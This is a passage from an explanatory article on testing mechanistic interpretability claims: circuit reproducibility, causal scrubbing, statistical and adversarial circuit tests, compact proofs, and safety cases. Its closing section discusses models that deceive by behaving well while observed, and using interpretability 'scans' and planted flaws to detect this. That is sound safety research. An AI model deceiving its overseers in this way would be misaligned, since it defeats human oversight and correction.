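- the measure used to evaluate the circuit
- the threshold for accepting it
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The *flip rate* is the probability that two of these, picked at random, lead to different statements. It is approximately

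1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of combinations that give each statement. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

These two statements might be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other. The IOI circuit runs from Duplicate Token heads in early layers to Name Movers in late ones. A search that keeps the ten strongest edges could find mostly late heads, while one that keeps a thousand could add many early components, and each summary would be accurate for its own list. A fairer measure compares only which layers dominate in circuits of equal size. The flip rate then falls to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits found by search therefore agree more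 often than random ones, but more than a quarter of the pairs still differ in which layers dominate.

Fixing any single choice didn't solve the problem either. The evaluation measure mattered most and the seed hardly mattered, but even when every analyst used the same measure, the flip rate was still 59.4%.

### Why the circuits are interchangeable in one study and not in another

Mahale's circuits, unlike those of Makou and colleagues, didn't do the same job. Mahale measured this with *Cohen's kappa*,

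κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two circuits behaved alike in about 60% of comparisons, but κ was only 0.015, so chance alone would account for almost all of that.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and task | Five Pythia models, copying a sequence | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| What varied | How common the tokens were, and repeated runs | Seven choices by the analyst |
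| Different circuits | Often different edges, with a shared core | Median pair shares 4% of its edges |
| Same function? | Largely interchangeable | Hardly more agreement than chance |

Makou and colleagues used the same search method, ACDC, on different texts. Repeated searches could keep different edges, but the aim was always to find a circuit that copies. Mahale varied the aim, for example by switching between zero and mean ablation, so the circuits needn't behave alike.

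Many of Mahale's circuits may also have been poor. A third of them had only 10 of the graph's 32,491 edges. More than half came from a measure called comprehensiveness, which is usually how much removing a circuit harms the model. Almost every circuit passed this measure, while 63% to 78% failed each of the other three. A circuit can be important to the model without being able to do the task alone, and there is little reason to expect two such fragments to agree.

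The results are therefore compatible. A low κ shows that published methods, run with defensible settings, return circuits that can't replace one another, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many separate mechanisms for IOI. It is unclear whether the circuits would still fail to replace one another if each first had to perform the task well. The studies also used different tasks, and neither applied both kinds of variation to the same task.

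### Can several descriptions be true at once?

One could reply that science often has several good descriptions of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in terms of forces or energies and get the same predictions. They also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. On that view, two explanations that both do so are both good, and we don't need to choose between them.

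The reply works when one description can be translated into the other. "Not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are the same claim about the same neurons. A coset function and a weighted sum of matrix entries can be the same function, and a list of five neurons can be part of a longer list. In these cases it is a mistake to call one description "the" circuit or "the" algorithm, and a researcher can correct it by saying what the descriptions share.

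Two explanations can't be reconciled as different descriptions of the same computation when they disagree about something testable. For example, the two pronoun rules give opposite answers when both people have the same gender. Whether a network multiplies two matrices is also testable, because editing the step where it supposedly does so would have a different effect if it didn't. Two circuits that give different answers when run alone can't both be complete accounts of the model's behaviour, though each may describe a part of it.

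Anyone who takes the pragmatic view also has to specify which predictions count. Either pronoun rule perfectly predicts the model's behavior on the sentences in an experiment, so someone who only cares about those sentences can use whichever is more convenient. But people usually want an explanation because they hope to predict what the model does on untested inputs, where rival explanations can differ.

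## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

To choose between rival explanations, researchers need a test that at least one of them fails, but often they all score well on faithfulness. Other tests check what the parts of a circuit compute, or check the explanation method by applying it to cases where researchers already know the answer.

### Causal scrubbing

Suppose someone claims that a head in the IOI circuit matters only because it records which of the two names comes first. If so, swapping in the head's output from any other sentence with the same name order should make no difference. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method called *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. It makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in one run, and measures how much worse the model performs.

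A hypothesis has three parts: the network written out as a graph of computations, a simpler graph that a person can understand, and a list matching each node in the simpler graph to the network node it stands for. Under the hypothesis, network nodes that aren't on the list don't matter.

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each node that matters and feeds into the current one, draw a random input that gives it the same value in the simpler graph as the reference does. This input becomes the reference for that node.
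3. For nodes that feed into the current one but supposedly don't matter, use their activations on an unrelated random input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each node that matters, back to the start of the network.
5. Compute the network's output from these mixed activations and record the loss.
6. Average the loss over many reference inputs.

Redwood Research reports the result as

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

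where L_shuffled is the loss when the labels are randomly shuffled. A score of 100% means that the replacements did no harm on average.

For example, suppose a network receives three numbers, and its components A, B and C feed into D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A tests whether the first number is above 3, B tests whether the second is, and D answers "true" if either test succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't affect the answer. The reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "true".

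| Node | Value to preserve | Inputs that qualify | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | True | First or second number above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | True, since 8 is above 3 | First number above 3 | (6, 1, 2) |
| B | False, since 0 is not above 3 | Second number 3 or less | (9, 2, 5) |
| C | None | All | (1, 7, 3) |

A now receives 6 as its first number and B receives 2 as its second, while their other numbers come from unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true". But if D requires both numbers to be above 3, the network outputs "true" on (5, 6, 7) and "false" with these substitutions, so the loss rises.

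Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The score was 88% after adding a detailed account of how the first two heads work, 84% after adding one for the third head instead, and 72% with both. The full explanation was therefore roughly right but had some details wrong or missing. A single run of the test with both accounts used activations from up to 51 strings.

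In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads recovered 35% of performance. This rose to 86% after researchers revised the hypothesis, for instance by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

The revised hypothesis also let information flow along more paths. A hypothesis that rules out less permits fewer replacements, so a score can rise because the explanation has become vaguer. For example, if a network makes no mistakes, the hypothesis "the network computes the right answer" scores 100% without explaining how the network computes it.

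#### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small graphs whose computation is known. In one experiment, 24 hypotheses gave different orders in which a graph might add four digits. The loss rose with the number of intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong, as it should in a good test.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a false hypothesis that gets a perfect score from causal scrubbing. A graph adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't affect the output, so causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. A quarter of the time, this changes 1 to −1, which cancels the mistake and reduces the error to 0. Another quarter of the time, it changes −1 to 1, which raises the error to 4. Otherwise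 the error stays at 2, so the average is still 2. Checking the errors on individual inputs would have shown that the hypothesis was false.

Omitting parts of the model that hurt performance can also inflate the score. In Redwood Research's example, a hypothesis that leaves out the Negative Name Movers gains some performance, which can hide the loss from leaving out something useful.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two descriptions of a node that sort the dataset's inputs into the same groups. In the pronoun example, if every sentence pairs a man with a woman, "the first person is male" and "the second person is female" are true of the same sentences, so swapping activations can't show which of them a late node records. Adding to the hypothesis that the information comes only from the first name helps, because causal scrubbing then replaces the second name's signal with one from a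 random sentence. The model sometimes receives signals from two men or two women as a result, and it will make mistakes if it relies on the second name.

The standard version is also limited in practice because it only swaps activations between inputs with exactly the same hypothesised value. This makes it awkward for continuous quantities and requires a dataset that contains matching inputs. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes, which would expose omissions like the Negative Name Movers.

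A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so failing this test is more informative than passing it. In a later comment, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, still considers its score the most reasonable measure of how much someone has explained. He thinks few researchers adopted the method partly because it rightly made their explanations look bad. He calls Redwood Research's own results on IOI mediocre. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, where an explanation of modular addition held up.

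### Statistical tests of a circuit

Causal scrubbing gives a percentage but no threshold for accepting an explanation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into tests that it either passes or fails:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit should outperform the model on about half of the prompts. If s(C, x) and s(M, x) are the scores of the circuit and the model on prompt x, the requirement is |P(s(C, x) > s(M, x)) − ½| < 0.1.
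- *Independence.* When the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality.* Every edge should matter. To decide what counts as mattering, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. Removing a real edge should have a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals.

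They applied the tests to two circuits in transformers built from known programs and to four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" characters (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
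| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. The circuits that passed at least one came from much smaller models. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit and the model. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt fails, while one whose logit difference is 5 above on half the prompts and 5 below on the rest passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data provide strong evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

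They also compared the circuits with 100 random ones, which is a much easier test to pass. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This rules out luck, but even random circuits that large often lack edges the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, it keeps all 20 only 12% of the time.

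In knockout tests on IOI and Greater-Than, replacing only the circuit's edges with their values from another prompt did more damage than replacing every edge in the model. This is probably because replacing every edge gives the model's ordinary output on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit's edges mixes signals from the two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit.

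These tests, like the three criteria Wang and colleagues used, don't examine what the parts do, so they complement causal scrubbing but can't replace it.

### Networks with nothing to find

If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing, the explanation came from the method or the data. DAS's success on an MLP with random weights therefore casts serious doubt on the explanations it finds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for most kinds of interpretability method.

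Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these maps still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extract features that look interpretable from transformers with random weights. So a feature being readable isn't evidence that the model learned it, though these results don't make the features of trained models meaningless.

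The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. With 10,000 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone produces about 500 positive results.

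Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Several principal components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this from the activations more accurately than chance. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn to respond to words like "terrible" even though the network has not been trained.

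Their remedy is to run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

One test compared probes on trained models with probes on 20 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the copies. The final layers of Pythia-160M encoded the locations of places better than copies that kept the word embeddings but had random weights after them.

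With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the real network has to beat every copy to reach the 5% threshold. This leaves no room to correct for testing several layers, and the salmon result came from failing to correct for multiple tests. A standard correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. In the sentiment test, the probe didn't demonstrate that training had added information about sentiment, but BERT may still have such information.

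The comparison tests different things depending on what is randomised. Keeping the embeddings, as in the Pythia experiment, tests what the later layers add. Running a pruning method on a nonsense task applies the same idea to the task instead of the weights. Both controls catch methods that would produce an explanation for any network or task. However, a method can pass because it detects real structure in the trained network and still misdescribe that structure.

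#### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Méloux and colleagues consider this a very low bar and propose a broader framework, in which researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from data. They first have to specify three things: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a class of explanations to choose from, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation e then minimises

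L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

For IOI, the questions could be "what does the model output if we replace these heads?", the explanations could be sets of heads, and D could be the KL divergence. If several explanations tie for the lowest L, the question has no unique answer, and a researcher should report all of them or a probability distribution over them.

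In these terms, two analysts who ablate differently have chosen different distributions μ. But the framework doesn't specify which questions to ask, and adding questions to separate rival explanations requires more experiments. The researchers call the framework tentative.

### Networks with known answers

The opposite control is a network whose mechanism is known. Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, converts a program written in the language RASP into a transformer that runs it. Tracr produced the two built circuits that passed all of Shi's tests. One attention head can compute the proportion of "x" characters, for example, by weighting every character so far equally and averaging a value that is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. A researcher can then check whether a method finds this head and describes it correctly.

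In 2024, Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of small "semi-synthetic" transformers with known mechanisms. Geng and colleagues used ten of its tasks, with reference circuits of 72 to 587 edges, to test whether faithfulness scores are higher for the right circuit. When activations outside the reference circuits were resampled, the circuits still gave the model's answer at least 97% of the time.

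Even so, the scores sometimes ranked a worse circuit higher. On one task, zero ablation misranked 72% of the pairs that compared the reference with an edited version of the same size. On average, the circuits it wrongly ranked higher reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often. In pretrained models, such a result could mean that the published circuit is itself wrong, but that explanation is much less plausible here.

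On another task, the score always ranked the reference above the edited circuits, but it misranked up to 18% of the pairs of edited circuits. A search usually has only imperfect circuits to choose from, so a score that reliably ranks the reference first can still lead to a poor choice among them.

Even when a model's mechanism is known, it may be unclear which edges belong in the correct circuit. InterpBench's evaluation keeps or removes whole nodes, while many search methods work with edges. Geng and colleagues found that copying only the edges listed in the benchmark could leave out contributions that its evaluation preserves, so they kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that which edges count as necessary in Tracr models can depend on the ablation used.

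Success on these networks may not carry over to language models. A compiled transformer runs one short program, while a language model does many things with the same components and often has backups and opposing heads. Shi's results are consistent with this, since the built circuits passed every test and the GPT-2 circuits passed none. A method that fails on a known mechanism is suspect, but success there is only weak evidence that it will work on a language model. Liu and Chen's approach of adding hidden pathways to pretrained models is a useful middle ground because most of the network is real.

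### Searching for the worst prompts

Most of the tests so far average over prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead looks for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. For each of three circuits, it combines 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supply the replacement activations, and measures the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on all million pairs.

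| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the averages are high. If the model were certain of an answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of only e^−5.15, or 0.6%. The averages are high partly because the test is harsher than usual. In the original IOI data, the two prompts in a pair differed only in the names, but here they could also differ in objects and places.

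The prompts on which the circuit matches the model worst are more informative than the numbers. For IOI, they often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences. The dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit could do even worse on others. Zhang and colleagues later traced many of GPT-2's own IOI errors to the object, which suggests that the 2024 search had found something the circuit really omits.

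In seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit, the replacement activations came from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" although the word didn't appear in the prompt it was completing. Something outside the circuit was therefore passing on parameter names.

The Greater-Than circuit's ten worst cases look harmless, since the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's in all of them. These cases combined a late starting year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a replacement prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any answer. A large divergence identifies prompts to check, but someone has to read them to tell whether the explanation is wrong.

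How many prompts are enough? If someone tests n independent prompts and takes the value at percentile p + ε in the sample, it is at least as high as the true percentile p with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2nε²).

An exact calculation gives a smaller number of prompts than this formula. Being 95% sure that the sample's 96th percentile is no lower than the true 95th requires 1,282 prompts. Being 99.9% sure that the sample's 99.95th percentile is no lower than the true 99.9th requires 31,236. The million pairs provide much less evidence here than a million independent samples would, because they reuse the same prompts.

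These bounds cover only prompts like those in the sample. Although the search is called "adversarial", it draws prompts at random from a template rather than constructing difficult ones, so it can't find failures on kinds of sentences the template never produces.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A test of an explanation is more convincing if the researcher writes down a prediction first, because a researcher who adjusts an explanation after every failure can make it fit almost any result. Psychologists adopted this practice, known as pre-registration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and Méloux and colleagues recommend it for interpretability.

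Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say that one could have predicted the Greater-Than circuit's worst cases in advance, but they explained them afterwards, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Gao's group, by contrast, used a circuit to predict that long lists would confuse a model about nesting depth.

A prediction is a stronger test of an explanation if it is precise and rival explanations don't share it. Many mechanisms could fail on long lists, such as any that attends less to distant tokens. But if a head averages a signal of 1 from a single bracket over all the text so far, the signal should be 0.05 after 20 tokens and 0.005 after 200. It should also depend on the number of tokens, not on how far back the bracket is. A researcher can check both predictions in the original model. Correct predictions still don't prove the explanation, because a rival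 nobody has thought of may predict the same thing.

### Which test for which failure

No single test covers all the failures. Seth and colleagues built their toolkit to report six diagnostics because a different ablation can change which search method looks best. The table matches each failure to the test most likely to expose it.

| Failure | Test most likely to expose it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
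| A label fits only some text | Try the label on another dataset, including weak activations | Text unlike either dataset |
| A patched direction uses a pathway the model doesn't | Null-space check, and the same search on random weights | Directions that only partly use a real pathway |
| A patch causes abnormal activations | Hold later neurons within their natural ranges | Abnormal combinations of normal values |
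| Later components compensate for an ablation | Freeze them, then ablate them jointly | Whether the model learned to compensate |
| Omitted components cancel out | Ablate random subsets of the components outside the circuit | Rare combinations |
| A simplified model works only on familiar inputs | Compare it with the original on new kinds of input | Kinds of input nobody tried |
| A replacement model skips a step | Change that step directly in the original model | How much the ordinary answer depends on the step |
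| A search creates the behaviour it finds | Give it a nonsense task | Wrong details in circuits for real tasks |
| A score prefers the worse circuit | Use several ablations, and try the score on known mechanisms | Complications absent from those networks |
| An average hides failures | Read the worst prompts | Failures outside the sample |
| A part has the wrong description | Causal scrubbing, with the loss on each input | Descriptions that sort the inputs identically |
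| Several explanations pass | Find an input or intervention on which they disagree | Rivals nobody has thought of |

### Checking one circuit in order

A sensible first step is to run quick checks that could rule out an explanation. For example, one could test the claim that the 26 heads of the IOI circuit choose the name by finding the repeated name and copying the other.

1. Write down the claim, the sentences it covers and some predictions. This claim implies that the object being given shouldn't affect the choice of name.
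2. Check that the method doesn't succeed everywhere. For a learned mask or a DAS direction, this means a nonsense task or random weights. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, so random circuits are a more suitable comparison, and the IOI circuit beats them easily.
3. Score the circuit with at least two ablations, and separate the prompts that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The IOI circuit reproduces far fewer of the errors, so it is already clear that something is missing.
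4. Read the worst prompts. They point to the object, which contradicts the prediction in step 1.
5. Ablate random subsets of the heads outside the circuit, and look for compensation by freezing later heads. This shows whether the missing parts matter only for rare errors or also affect ordinary answers.
6. Test the descriptions of the heads with causal scrubbing, looking at individual sentences as well as the average.
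7. Try sentences on which rival explanations disagree. Mentioning Mary a second time is one such test, and neither of the two simple rules predicted the result.

When an explanation fails one of these checks, the researcher can continue the investigation but should first narrow the claim. For IOI, the claim that the 26 heads account for GPT-2 small's choice of name fails. The narrower claim that the S-Inhibition heads help determine which name the Name Movers avoid passes, because patching those four heads reverses the model's answer.

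## What circuit analysis can contribute to a safety guarantee

Knowing that four heads in GPT-2 small influence its choice of a name helps researchers, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs support for a much broader claim about how it will behave in use. The strongest such claim is a *guarantee* that the model will not behave harmfully on any input in a stated set. Most evidence about AI systems is weaker and only makes harmful behaviour seem more or less likely.

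A *safety case* is one way to organise such evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, according to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. Because "acceptably safe" allows some risk, a safety case can succeed without guaranteeing safety.

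*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four categories of argument that a developer could make for a model's safety, one of which is that the model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Capability tests bear on that argument more directly than circuit explanations do. Circuit explanations would matter more if the model could do serious harm and the developer had to argue that it won't.

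### From a circuit to a claim of safety

Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding agent never uses a password without permission. Its researchers have found a circuit that seems to decide whether the agent uses a password it comes across. To get from the circuit to the claim, they need all of these premises:

1. The experiments found how the unmodified agent makes this decision. They didn't if a patch worked through a pathway that the agent doesn't normally use, or if the researchers traced the circuit in a replacement model that skips a step. Two competent analysts might also file different circuits with a regulator.
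2. Each part computes what its label says. A feature labelled "has permission" might respond only to certain phrases.
3. Nothing outside the circuit can make the agent use a password. A search can miss a component whose effect another one usually cancels, or one that takes over only when others are missing.
4. The circuit works in the same way on every input in the set. Simplified networks, and circuits extracted from one sentence template, have often failed on new inputs.
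5. The algorithm in the explanation never leads to unauthorised use on any of these inputs. Someone has to prove this, and a description a few sentences long is usually too vague for a proof. The parts of the computation that it leaves out may also be large enough to change the decision.
6. The set covers the situations the agent will meet, and "without permission" covers the harm the company cares about. Studying the network can't establish this. Further training could also change the agent and make the whole analysis out of date.

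If the six premises were independent and each were 90% likely to be true, there would be only a 53% chance that all of them were true. A high faithfulness score doesn't help much, because it mainly supports the third premise, and only for prompts like those tested.

Circuit analysis is better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out, because showing that a model is unsafe takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. If the circuit suggests that the agent will misuse a password in some unusual situation, the researchers can try that situation on the unmodified agent. One confirmed failure refutes the company's claim, even if the explanation is wrong in other respects. Gao's group used a circuit in this way to predict their model's mistakes on long lists.

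### How much 99% agreement leaves open

Suppose a circuit never behaves harmfully, and that it agrees with the model on a share A of prompts. The model can then behave harmfully only on the remaining prompts, so

P(harm) ≤ 1 − A.

With 99% agreement, the limit is 1%. For a model that handles 10 million requests a day, this allows up to 100,000 harmful responses a day. The bound also assumes that the requests resemble the test prompts. If some kinds of prompt are up to w times as common in use as they were in the test, the limit becomes

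P(harm in use) ≤ w(1 − A).

When w is 100, the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing. An attacker who finds one harmful prompt can send it every time.

Scores that average over prompts can hide rare failures even more thoroughly. Suppose a model's logit difference between refusing and complying with a dangerous request is 4 on 9,999 prompts and −4 on one. If the score divides the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, a circuit with a difference of 4 on every prompt scores 4/3.9992, or 100.02%. Yet on that one prompt, the circuit favours refusing by about 55 to 1 and the model favours complying by the same odds. The IOI circuit's high agreement with GPT-2 small similarly hides the model's errors that the circuit fails to reproduce.

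Ordinary testing can give a tighter bound than the circuit does. If a model behaves well on n random prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Three million prompts without a failure would put the rate below about one in a million, or fewer than about ten failures a day at 10 million daily requests. This bound also covers only prompts like those in the sample. A circuit explanation can improve on testing only if it lets someone reason about untested inputs.

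### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could also run each model on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

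The explanation of these models is that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets several hundred times the weight of 45. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy by writing a program that calculates a number from the model's weights. They prove that this number can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measure the proof's length by how much computation the program needs. Running the model on every input gives an exact answer but the longest proof. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which inputs can share a check.

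For the input (10, 20, 50, 30), the right answer is 50. Attention outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of 10 and 20 can't mislead the model more than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right on (10, 10, 50, 30), (20, 20, 50, 30) and the other inputs that simplify the original in this way, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

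Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For example, a number's attention weight barely depends on which number comes last, so the program can group many small numbers together and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. In general, the program assumes that the parts of the model not covered by the explanation take the values that would hurt accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. Unlike a mean or resampled value, the worst value can't make a circuit look better than it is.

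| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Shorter than cubic, with two matrices approximated | 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lower it far more, for much smaller further savings in computation.

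The first shorter proof uses an understanding of the model to tighten its bound. Suppose the program must find the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z would take too long. Let f be 0 when y is A and 10 when y is B, and let g be 10 when y is A and 0 when y is B. The sum is always 10. But if the program finds the lowest value of each function separately, it gets 0 + 0, because it uses a different y for each. Someone who knows that g depends mainly on y can add g's average over z to f before looking for the lowest value, which gives the correct answer of 10. In the models, the same idea raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

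The 95.3% bound leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unproven. The models get only about 13,000 inputs wrong on average, so for most of the unproven inputs, the models are right but the proof is too crude to show it. The proof certifies each of the other inputs individually, so it guarantees correct answers on a stated set of inputs, which no faithfulness score can do.

The tightness of the bound also indicates how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely, although in the clearest case the relationship explained only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations obtained by other methods. A vague explanation would do badly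 on this test because the program would have to allow for many worst cases.

#### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's weight matrices and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the bound on accuracy was useless.

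It gets worse in deeper networks. If each layer can magnify an error in its input by at most a factor of K and adds a new error of at most δ, the limit after layer ℓ is

ε_ℓ = K · ε_(ℓ−1) + δ.

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error reaches about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty. The real error may stay small because the individual errors partly cancel, but the proof can't use this unless someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation.

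They suggest aiming for the typical case instead. If 100 independent errors of 0.01 have random signs, their total is usually around 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. Assuming independence could therefore give a much smaller error estimate. But that estimate would not be a guarantee, and it would be least reliable on inputs chosen to make the errors share a sign.

#### How far the method has got

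*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* later examined networks that multiply group elements and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Those networks are also small, and someone had to write each proof by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A *crosscoder* is like a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof assumes that one feature dominates each MLP neuron's input and counts the influence of all the others as error. The researchers tried this on a model that writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2 small. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for only about 30% of the features' total input to a neuron. Training with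 a penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

The method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but the error was still too large to give one for the whole model. Its developers say that it isn't yet practical for large models. They found a similar trade-off between accuracy and the dominance of one feature in Pythia models of very different sizes. This suggests that the training penalty works in larger models, but it doesn't prove anything about their performance.

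*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification tools to find circuits that provably agree with the model across a continuous region of inputs. The tools can also certify agreement across a continuous range of patched values, so the result depends less on one arbitrary replacement. These guarantees are much stronger than agreement on a sample. A region around an image can include every slightly brighter version of it, but nobody knows how to define a region that contains every way of asking an agent to use a password. Proving that the outputs match also doesn't test whether the labels on the circuit's parts are correct.

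### Can interpretability find deception?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for a reliable diagnosis, which is weaker than a proof. He argues that developers can't rule out deception by observing a model's behaviour, because a deceptive model would behave well while they were observing it. He wants them to be able to give a model a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in its safeguards. They could then correct the model and scan it again.

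Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was encouraged by circuit tracing, including the graph that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and by an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. He also admitted that much was missing, since Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

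The experiment with the planted flaw is the more relevant of the two, because researchers can measure how often a scan finds a flaw only if they know where the flaws are. Suppose 10% of models have a serious hidden problem, and a scan flags 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. A clean scan would lower the chance of a problem from 10% to about 1.2%. That would be valuable evidence, but the estimate holds only if natural problems are as easy to find as planted ones.

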